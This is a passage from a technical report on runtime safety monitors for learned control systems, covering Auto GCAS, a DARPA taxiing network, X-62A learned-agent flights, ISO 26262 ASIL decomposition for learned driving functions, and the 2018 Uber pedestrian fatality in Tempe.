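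Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. That count may be out of date, because the company's page gives it alongside plans for 2020, and in December 2026 the head of its Israeli business said the system had saved at least that many. She was announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The US Navy also plans to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, Aviation Week reported in September 2026.

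Measuring a monitor's effectiveness requires counting the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as its saves. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the preventable share at 98%. Twelve saves are too few to confirm that figure, because even with no misses they would show with 95% confidence only that the system prevents more than about 78% of these crashes.

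If the 98% figure is right, Auto GCAS cuts such crashes by a factor of 50. That is a very large gain for a fighter fleet, but only because trained pilots seldom put an aircraft on course to hit the ground. A learned controller that did so once a week would still crash about once a year with Auto GCAS.

Auto GCAS is close to ideal in its independence from the pilot. It senses the hazard without the pilot's help, and whatever makes a pilot pass out doesn't affect its terrain map. It can't avoid obstacles missing from the map, such as a new mast. The Air Force approved it for routine military service, which goes well beyond experimental permission but is not civil certification. The function it guards is not a learned one.

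### A neural network on the taxiway

The Collins Aerospace project applied the 2017 edition of F3269 to a real learned component. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it under its Assured Autonomy programme, and the team built its demonstration on a Boeing platform called Deep Taxi. The network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline of the runway or taxiway, and a conventional controller steered accordingly. The safety requirement was to stay on the pavement. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how monitors enforced it.

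Three of them estimated the same distance by conventional means:

| Monitor | How it estimated the distance from the centreline | When the system used it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | Added up the aircraft's measured velocity over time | By preference |
| Computer vision | Found the painted line with edge and pattern detection | When GPS was missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Added up measured accelerations over time | When both of the others were missing |

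A selector continually chose the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager used that estimate and data on the aircraft's braking to predict where the aircraft would stop, then issued one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to correct itself. It also avoided needless halts, which would leave the aircraft standing on the runway as a hazard to others. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data, but the system used it only to decide when normal taxiing could resume.

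To test the design, the team deliberately trained networks poorly. They trained one only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe both times. These runs showed that the architecture could contain a defect its designers had planted, but measuring how effective the monitors were would have required many more runs and defects that nobody had chosen in advance.

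Formal verification covered the logic that connected the components. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that the software met them. It also wrote a contract for each component, stating its assumptions about inputs and guarantees about outputs, and used the AGREE tool to check that the contracts were compatible. This work proved nothing about the network and could not prove that a monitor's estimate was right at a given moment. Because the selector chose among estimates by confidence rather than by vote, it would choose a wrong estimate if that estimate's confidence was high enough.

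None of the three monitors used the network's output, so they could sense the hazard without it, but they were not fully independent of the network or of each other. The vision monitor also needed camera images, so glare or fog could make it and the network fail together. Glare and fog do not affect GPS, but the design used the vision estimate to reset the GPS position, and either of the two could supply the inertial monitor's starting point. So if the vision monitor mistook a tar seam for the centreline, the error could spread to the other two. The inertial monitor also drifts quickly without correction. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, becomes a position error of 18 metres in a minute.

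Cofer raised a broader doubt about whether engineers can always find a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the learned component. Taxiing is a favourable case because the hazard is a distance that older instruments can measure, and the fallback is to brake. The programme's next problems were harder, and included keeping clear of other aircraft and deciding whether to abandon a landing or reject a take-off. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and past a certain speed on the runway, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing.

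This was research, and no authority gave the architecture credit towards an approval. Later work on similar networks focused more on the learned component itself. He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* combined monitoring with statistical analysis of a centreline network, to help meet EASA's assurance objectives for machine learning. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* derived the assumptions that the network's behaviour must satisfy for a whole taxiing system to be safe. Engineers can test the network against those assumptions before it is used and monitor them in operation. An FAA-sponsored study of runway alignment also examined the learned component directly.

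Monitors with machine-generated proofs have since flown, though not to monitor a learned function. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe software that translates a monitor's specification into C code and then proves that the code behaves as specified. While developing the proof tool, they found several bugs in the translator, including one that gave the sign of zero as 1. NASA's Langley Research Center flew the resulting monitors on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The monitors could only raise alerts, so the flights did not include the recovery half of the pattern.

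### Learned agents in the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used a two-seat F-16, now called the X-62A VISTA, to test experimental flight controls for more than two decades. In 2022 the aircraft received new computers that could run learned agents, but it kept its existing protection system. The Air Current reports that this system, proven in the late 1990s, checks more than 200 limits that define the aircraft's safe operating envelope. When the aircraft nears a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The pilot can also disengage the agent at any time.

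In Simplex terms, the trips are the monitor and the switch, and the recovery function is part automatic and part human. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet he rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. The standards are commonly described as replacing verification with architecture. That description fits this aircraft better than it fits any of the standards, but it still fits only partly, because the teams first trained and tested their agents in simulation and then built up to the harder manoeuvres in stages.

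The arrangement let engineers change the software faster than ordinary certification would allow. In the first half of December 2022, agents from two programmes made 12 flights against simulated opponents. Engineers swapped one agent for another in minutes and could fly an updated one within hours. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited this speed to the safety trips. One of the programmes, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution, made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Its engineers retrained the agents daily, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight to fly the next morning.

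Over 21 flights, the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Under DO-178C at level A, each change would have needed its own requirements, traceability links and tests. The X-62A could fly without them because its limits describe the airframe and so stay valid whichever agent is flying.

In September 2023 an agent flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the automatic trips fired, which would be more useful for judging the agents. The flights are also weak statistical evidence, because 21 flights without an accident show with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 13% per flight. The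 case for safety depends much more on the trips' record since the 1990s.

The trips can detect excessive g-forces or an unsafe attitude without relying on the agent. They can miss an impending collision with another aircraft, because a jet can be well inside its own flight envelope when it hits something. In the dogfights, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, leaving a safety pilot very little time to notice a mistake and act. Planning each encounter in advance and working up from defensive manoeuvres probably did more to prevent a collision than the switch.

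A trip also ends whatever the agent was doing. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the same aircraft in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. It works out the smallest safety margin h along that path and then mixes two commands:

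command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the system starts to intervene. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and inside a geofence while the pilot deliberately tried to break through. But the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and it exceeded its 4g limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the commanded g-force at 4, but the real aircraft's response was more complex than the model used in the safety proof. If 4g were the predefined bound under F3269, each overshoot would count as a failure of the system. Singletary and colleagues suggest several remedies, including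 a lower cap on the command to add a safety margin.

The controller in those flights was a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related system that has guarded a neural network trained by trial and error, but only in simulations that included a model of the X-62A. Neither study provides flight evidence for this kind of blending around a learned agent.

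Learned agents have meanwhile taken on harder tasks. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that one had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A. Defence Industry Europe reported that the campaign covered more than 100 test points. Students at the school also gave feedback on algorithms that measure how closely an agent's flying matches its simulated results. This comparison could warn early that an agent has left the conditions it trained for, which a trip based on g-force or attitude can't do.

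In April 2026 an agent steered the aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated inputs. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the agent intercepted a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel project that installed another company's agent and tested enhanced rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Live sensing makes it harder to keep the monitor independent of the agent. If the agent gets the T-38's position wrong, a monitor that reads the same infrared sensor may get it wrong too, so the safety pilot's own view of the other jet becomes more important.

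All of these X-62A flights were military experiments with a safety pilot aboard, and the Air Force's permission to run them doesn't extend to routine service or civil aircraft. The work is now moving beyond the X-62A. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports the first flight of a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets an agent fly it without changes to the jet's core software. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. If the modified F-16s lack automatic protection comparable to the X-62A's safety trips, that pilot will have to catch more of the agent's errors unaided.

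## ISO 26262: splitting one safety requirement between two components

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles. Its Part 9 allows ASIL decomposition, in which a carmaker divides one strict safety requirement between two components and develops one of them with less rigour. In the most uneven split, one component keeps ASIL D, the strictest level, and the other drops to QM ("quality management"), which requires no special safety rigour. A carmaker can use this split to pair a learned driving function at QM with an assured monitor at ASIL D.

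These standards are commonly described as crediting architecture instead of verification. That description fits this rule well but is less accurate for the car standards as a group, because two companion documents, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, call for evidence about the learned component itself.

### How a hazard gets its ASIL

Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the failure would do harm. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the driver would find it difficult or impossible to prevent the harm.

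*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table for combining severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) ratings. The table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. An event rated S0 or C0 needs no ASIL.

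Suppose a car drifts out of its lane at motorway speed. The crash could kill someone (S3), and cars spend much of their time on such roads (E4). If an attentive driver can easily correct the drift (C1), the three numbers add up to 8 and the hazard gets ASIL B. If nobody is watching the road (C3), they add up to 10 and it gets ASIL D. Abbaspour and colleagues expect automation to raise the ASIL of other systems for the same reason. The rating doesn't depend on how likely the component is to fail, so a developer can't lower the ASIL by showing that a network seldom makes mistakes.

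Engineers first assign an ASIL to a safety goal, such as "the car shall not leave its lane unintentionally". Each requirement they derive from the goal inherits its ASIL. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a requirement that serves several goals inherits the highest of their ASILs. Without decomposition, a learned function that serves an ASIL D goal would therefore need ASIL D evidence.

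### The permitted splits

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011) lists the pairs into which engineers may split a requirement. The current 2018 edition keeps the same scheme.

| Original requirement | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

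In a label such as C(D), the letter outside the brackets gives the level of rigour with which engineers must develop the component, and the letter inside gives the ASIL of the safety goal. Engineers may split a requirement more than once, so C(D) can become B(D) + A(D). The D stays because both components still serve an ASIL D safety goal. Engineers may also choose stricter levels than the table requires.

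If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels in every permitted pair add up to the original level. QM components alone therefore cannot satisfy a requirement with an ASIL, however many are combined.

In every split, the components must be sufficiently independent, and each must satisfy the original requirement "by itself". In general, engineers can't use decomposition to lower the ASIL of a switch that chooses between channels, so the switch in a Simplex design would stay at the original ASIL.

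*Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) describes a case that suits decomposition. A processor reads several sensors and starts an electric motor. Starting the motor by mistake is an ASIL D hazard only above a certain speed, so the engineers added a check that blocks it above that speed. The check alone changed no ASIL because it shared a processor, operating system, firmware and memory with the main program. The engineers then moved it to a simple programmable chip with its own clock and power supply, at about a tenth of the cost of a full microcontroller. The chip took D(D), and the main processor dropped to QM(D). A split into B(D) + B(D) would have required two processors running differently designed software, which Favaro and Piovesan considered prohibitively expensive.

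The chip meets the safety goal by itself because it needs only a speed reading. It doesn't have to check whether the main program should have started the motor.

### A learned driver at QM(D)

Now take a city car in which a learned function steers, accelerates and brakes while nobody watches the road. It might fail to brake for a pedestrian. The ratings are S3, E4 and C3, so the safety goal of not hitting a person in the car's path gets ASIL D. The carmaker splits the requirement as follows:

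- Learned driving function, QM(D): drive without hitting anyone in the car's path.
- Emergency-braking monitor, D(D): detect anyone in the car's path and stop the car in time.

ISO recommends giving the higher ASIL to the safety mechanism, because such mechanisms are generally smaller and simpler than the functions they guard. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, apply the same reasoning to machine learning. Once engineers have established that the two components are independent, they can treat the learned component as not safety-related and develop the monitor to the ASIL originally assigned to the learned component. Under ASTM F3269, guards inherit their assurance level in much the same way.

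This split is harder to achieve than it looks because the monitor must meet the safety requirement by itself. Suppose the learned function fails in one of every 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the monitor prevents 99% of the collisions that would follow. Multiplying the two rates gives one collision in 100,000 encounters, but ISO 26262 does not accept that figure as evidence that the requirement is met. A monitor that misses 1% of pedestrians does not meet the requirement alone, however well the learned function drives. The monitor has to be good enough for a car whose learned function might fail at any moment. This is strict, but it keeps engineers from relying on a product of two rates that may not be independent.

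QM(D) is slightly stricter than plain QM. Ordinary quality management can be enough to develop the learned function, but the carmaker still has to write a safety requirement for it, and its hardware remains subject to ASIL D targets.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the standard tacitly assumes a car is safe once a faulty function is switched off. This holds for Favaro and Piovesan's motor but not for an automated car in moving traffic. Where switching off the function can't prevent the harm, ISO 26262 requires the carmaker to show that the independent components will be available when needed. The city car's brakes and monitor must therefore keep working after the learned function has failed, and a stop in a live lane may need a further response.

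### Looking for shared causes

Dependent failure analysis is a search for reasons why two supposedly independent components might fail together. It covers common-cause failures, in which one event disables both, and cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes the other to fail. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* added guidance on the analysis in 2018, including an annex with a framework for finding such failures.

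For the city car, engineers would list everything that connects the learned function to the monitor, then check whether each connection could plausibly make both fail. If it could, they would change the design to remove the connection or to ensure that the failure leaves the car in a safe state, and then test the remedy. They would repeat the analysis whenever the design changes, including when a network is retrained.

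| What the two share | How both could fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A voltage drop shuts down both computers | A separate supply for the monitor |
| Sensors | Dirt on the camera hides a pedestrian from both | A different type of sensor in another position |
| Maps | A new crossing is missing, so neither expects pedestrians | A monitor that works without the map |
| Requirements | One document defines pedestrians as upright, so both ignore a person lying in the road | Separate teams that start from the hazard |
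| Training data | Neither network has seen people in wheelchairs at night | Separately collected data, or a monitor without learning |

Engineers can test whether separate power supplies protect the monitor by cutting one and seeing whether the monitor still runs. They have no comparable test for shared training data, because nobody can list everything a data set lacks.

Checklists help with some of these connections. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, from an open-source car software project, covers shared memory and processing time, corrupted messages, common inputs and programs that block each other. It also lists development by the same people, with the same methods, or in the same social and cultural context. It has no entry for training data, and it rates every item as of medium importance, so engineers have to decide which matter most.

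Separate sensors can still fail from a shared cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor appears to work normally. Delays or frozen frames can also corrupt the data before software combines the sensors' outputs. Even sensors as different as a camera and a radar can both send the monitor a wrong position if they depend on the same faulty calibration.

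Sari and Reuss (2019), in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, propose extending dependent failure analysis (DFA) to the limits of the technology. An analysis confined to faults would miss the effect of heavy rain, which can impair a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) even when neither is broken.

### If independence cannot be shown

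If engineers can't show sufficient independence, both components inherit the original ASIL. In the city car, the learned driving function returns from QM(D) to ASIL D, so the carmaker needs the ASIL D evidence that decomposition was meant to avoid.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated how much of that evidence a developer could produce. They took the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends for software and gave double weight to those it highly recommends. Then they counted which ones remained usable under two handicaps:

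| Handicap | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A network that recognises pedestrians usually has both limitations, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable. Being unable to interpret the model hinders testing only a little, since engineers can compare its outputs with a specification without looking inside, but it hinders verification much more, because inspections and walkthroughs require someone to understand the implementation.

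An earlier count, in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), was more encouraging. It covered techniques for individual software units and included those that developers could adapt. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) reports the result of that count as 70% of the highly recommended techniques, but notes that it did not cover how effective they are against the new kinds of failure. Neither count suggests that a carmaker could bring a learned driver up to ASIL D by following the standard as written, so the practical response to a failed independence argument is to redesign the monitor.

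### Why the hardware targets stay the same

Decomposition lowers the rigour required to guard against systematic faults, which are mistakes in requirements, design or code. It does not change the targets for random hardware failures. FS Micro, a functional safety consultancy, explains that a processor at QM(D) counts as QM for systematic failures but as ASIL D for random hardware failures.

Random failures come from causes such as wear or radiation, and engineers can estimate their rates. For ASIL D, the target is below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose the learned function and the monitor run on separate computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the car checks both before every one-hour trip. If the failures are independent, the chance that both computers fail on the same trip is

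10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is a hundred times better than the target. The calculation already includes the benefit of having two computers, so relaxing the target as well would count that benefit twice. Software has no comparable calculation, so the standard uses the pairs of letters to give credit for redundancy there.

### A monitor that has to recognise people

Favaro and Piovesan's chip had to compare one number with a threshold, whereas the emergency-braking monitor has to detect people. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. A developer can reject some false detections with partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. But people learn such categories partly from examples, and software that recognises them probably has to as well.

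The main objection to using decomposition for automated driving is that if the monitor contains a neural network, that network needs ASIL D evidence, so the carmaker has moved the problem from the driving function to the monitor. Morikawa and Matsubara note that IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, also recommends against using AI to correct faults. Designers have three main replies.

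A monitor might use lidar and conventional geometry, instead of a neural network, to detect anything solid in the car's path and brake for it without identifying it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) builds on a design of this kind, which puts a simple, verifiable safety layer beneath a learned perception system. Its proof assumes that the safety layer never fails within its verified domain, so engineers must show that this domain includes the obstacles that matter, such as a person lying on the road or a child partly hidden by a parked car.

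A monitor that only detects objects in the car's path may also react too late. At 50 km/h, a car that takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 15 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 24 km/h, even with a perfect monitor. A good driver might have slowed down on seeing the person turn towards the road. To do the same, the monitor would have to predict what people will do, which is harder than detecting them. If it braked for everyone near the kerb instead, the car could hardly drive through a city.

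*Synergistic Simplex* tries to improve the simple layer by giving it some learned outputs, such as lane position. The safety guarantee still holds if the function that supplies these outputs is independent of the one the monitor guards. The justification is that the car needs correct lane detection anyway, so using it in the monitor adds no new danger. This is reasonable within the proof, but it doesn't satisfy the decomposition rule, because a monitor that relies on an unassured lane detector can no longer meet an ASIL D requirement by itself.

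Engineers can narrow the monitor's task to a hazard that it can check without perception. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system. A violent steering movement could overwhelm the driver, so an ASIL D mechanism, which needs no camera, limits how hard the system can steer. The driver can correct a gentler drift out of the lane, so that failure is usually rated QM. Field tests can then check a target such as no more than one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, which takes about 3,000 failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence.

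This solution works well because the driver corrects the steering errors that the limiter lets through. It stops working at Level 3 driving automation, where the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over. A gentle drift then becomes as dangerous as a violent one, and a steering limiter can't detect whether the car is in its lane. Werling and colleagues conclude that every component involved in detecting and reacting to danger must then meet demanding safety requirements.

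Several diverse, imperfect detectors might be good enough together. In another example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes when at least two of three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. If their failures are independent, the combined system should miss about one pedestrian in 90,000. Testing the combined system as a single unit would take about 100,000 encounters to support the same estimate, 100 times as many.

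That saving is sensitive to small departures from independence, a problem that *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) analyses for redundant neural networks. If two networks each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two components each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and their failures are uncorrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. A correlation of just 0.01 raises this to about 11 in a million. Experiments on coincident failures suggest that some correlation is normal.

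Even independent networks would not solve the problem within ISO 26262, because the standard assigns levels according to development rigour. A low measured failure rate doesn't turn a QM component into an ASIL B one. Two learned channels could share an ASIL D requirement as B(D) + B(D) only if each met ASIL B. Morikawa and Matsubara explore a way around this, in which the car is in danger only if three or more diverse networks fail together, but they say they know of no rule other than decomposition that would lower each network's ASIL.

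Simpler sensing comes closest of these replies to what the rule requires, and it works best where it is acceptable for the car to stop for any solid object. None of the replies yields an ASIL D monitor that can by itself protect pedestrians in ordinary city traffic.

### Failures without a fault

A monitor can also meet ASIL D in full and still miss a pedestrian. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and "does not address the nominal performance" of the systems. A malfunction is a departure from the specification, so the standard helps little when the specification omits something. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If nobody specified that the car should slow down for them, driving into one at full speed isn't a malfunction, and the analysis produces no safety requirement.

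Learned perception can't fully meet a safety requirement even when the specification is clear. Suppose the car must detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system does this every time, so thorough testing will always find failures. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to correct every error they find, which is impossible for a component that will always have some error rate. The monitor's ASIL D rating reflects how carefully engineers built it, not how effective it is on the road.

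ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses this gap. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual road layout, that expose a weakness in a fault-free system. They set an acceptable level of remaining risk, for example that the car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. They then derive targets for particular types of scenario and test against them in simulation, on tracks and on roads. After release, they monitor the car's performance for conditions they missed.

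A QM rating under ISO 26262 does not exempt a hazard from assessment under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A learned perception component might wrongly judge a road suitable and encourage the driver to let go. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated this hazard QM because the driver remained responsible. It also rated the hazard S2 and C2, which the standard's table maps to QM only if exposure is low. ISO 21448 still required an assessment of the remaining risk. They assumed for illustration that this risk was too high, so the case shows how a hazard can be rated QM under ISO 26262 and still be found unacceptable under ISO 21448, but not how often this happens.

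ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a publicly available specification (a step short of a full international standard), adds requirements and guidance specific to AI. It covers selecting and checking training data, designing and testing the model, and arguing that the result is safe enough. Before it appeared, developers had to fit machine learning into documents designed for ordinary software, and Radlak and colleagues mapped out one way to do this. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO/PAS 8800 traces hazards back to weaknesses in development. For example, gaps in the training data can make a network less robust, and it may then give a wrong output on the road.

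ISO 26262 still governs the computers and conventional software on which a network runs, while ISO/PAS 8800 governs the network and the AI system around it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a learned estimator of battery charge, uses only these two because the system has no complex sensors. A car that interprets camera images also needs ISO 21448.

This makes the QM(D) label less useful in practice for a learned driver behind a monitor. The carmaker doesn't have to develop the network to ASIL D, but it still has to collect evidence about the network's data and performance. It also has less freedom to retrain than ASTM F3269 seems to allow, since Scholz and colleagues say that a model update must trigger a review of the safety assumptions.

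Werling and colleagues think the companion documents leave the hardest step undone. For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down an acceptable accident rate for the whole car into targets for its components, but it is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already done this. For BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, their team therefore built its own framework. The team measured how well components performed, analysed how their failures depended on each other, and estimated the remaining risk by simulating many dangerous situations. Unlike decomposition, this approach allows for imperfect components and gives credit for how they work together. It depends instead on how well the team measured the dependencies between failures.

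### The third edition

The third edition of ISO 26262 is still in draft. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026) shows that a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, opened on 14 October 2026. Part 9, which covers decomposition and dependent failure analysis, was at an earlier stage on 3 March, when ISO closed comments on a working draft. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast publication in 2027 and listed AI among the topics that the edition needs to cover. The scope of both drafts still excludes nominal performance, so carmakers will probably still need ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a network that has no fault but fails to detect a pedestrian.

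## Road vehicles: an emergency brake switched off, and rule-based checks on a learned driver

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with a factory emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, much like the monitor in the ISO 26262 example. The brake did nothing, because it switched off whenever Uber's automated system was driving. Mercedes-Benz and the chipmaker NVIDIA are now preparing the opposite arrangement for customers, in which a rule-based safety stack runs alongside a learned driving model. (A stack is the full set of software that turns sensor data into driving commands.)

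### Two braking systems in one car

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for switching off the factory brake, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The factory system's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. ASTM F3269 requires a switch that takes commands from exactly one source at a time, and the XC90 had no equivalent.

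Uber had solved both problems by the time it resumed testing nine months later. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system would take priority, and it now left the factory brake on.

Uber's own system could also brake, but its developers worried about false alarms. They defined an emergency as a situation that needed a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact.

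The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her past movements each time the label changed. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the one-second delay took up most of the remaining time. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

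The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres away when the delay began. Stopping in that distance from 43 mph takes a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². Tempe police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber's limit was 7 m/s². The jerk limit was even more restrictive, because at 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². Even without the one-second delay, the car would therefore have hit her at about 35 mph, or about 23 mph under the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash. Limits like these prevent needless violent braking, but they also left the system almost unable to respond to a late detection.

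Volvo simulated the factory brake in 20 versions of the crash, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for the woman to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The brake came on 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's system recognised the emergency. Much of the benefit therefore came from letting the car brake hard.

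These results are probably a little optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the simulated brake cut the car's speed by more than 30 mph in some runs, although its stated maximum for pedestrians was 28 mph. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, is better evidence. A standard XC90 approached a dummy pushing a bicycle and either avoided it or slowed significantly. Volvo and Uber were concerned about a second radar on the same frequency, and neither test included one.

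With the factory brake off and Uber's own braking restricted, safety depended on the operator. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the preceding curve. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one the previous autumn. No federal standard required Uber to verify either the driving system or a monitor, and Uber had no assured component guarding an unassured one, so this was not a case of architectural credit.

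### What false alarms cost

Uber removed one monitor because of conflicting commands and weakened another for fear of false alarms. Both pressures are likely to recur because a monitor's false alarms are much easier to notice than the crashes it prevents.

Suppose a learned driver gets into a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours, and an emergency brake prevents 90% of the resulting crashes. Suppose the brake also stops the car needlessly once every ten hours, and one in 1,000 of these stops causes a rear-end collision. Over 10,000 hours, the brake prevents 0.9 crashes and causes one. It may still be worth having, since a rear-end collision usually does less harm than hitting a pedestrian. But passengers will experience 1,000 needless stops and at most one useful one.

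If engineers then make the driver ten times safer, the brake prevents only 0.09 crashes over the same period and still causes one. A monitor that reduces crashes with a poor driver can therefore increase them with a better one, even though the monitor's performance has not changed.

Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. The figures do not show how many of these collisions followed needless braking.

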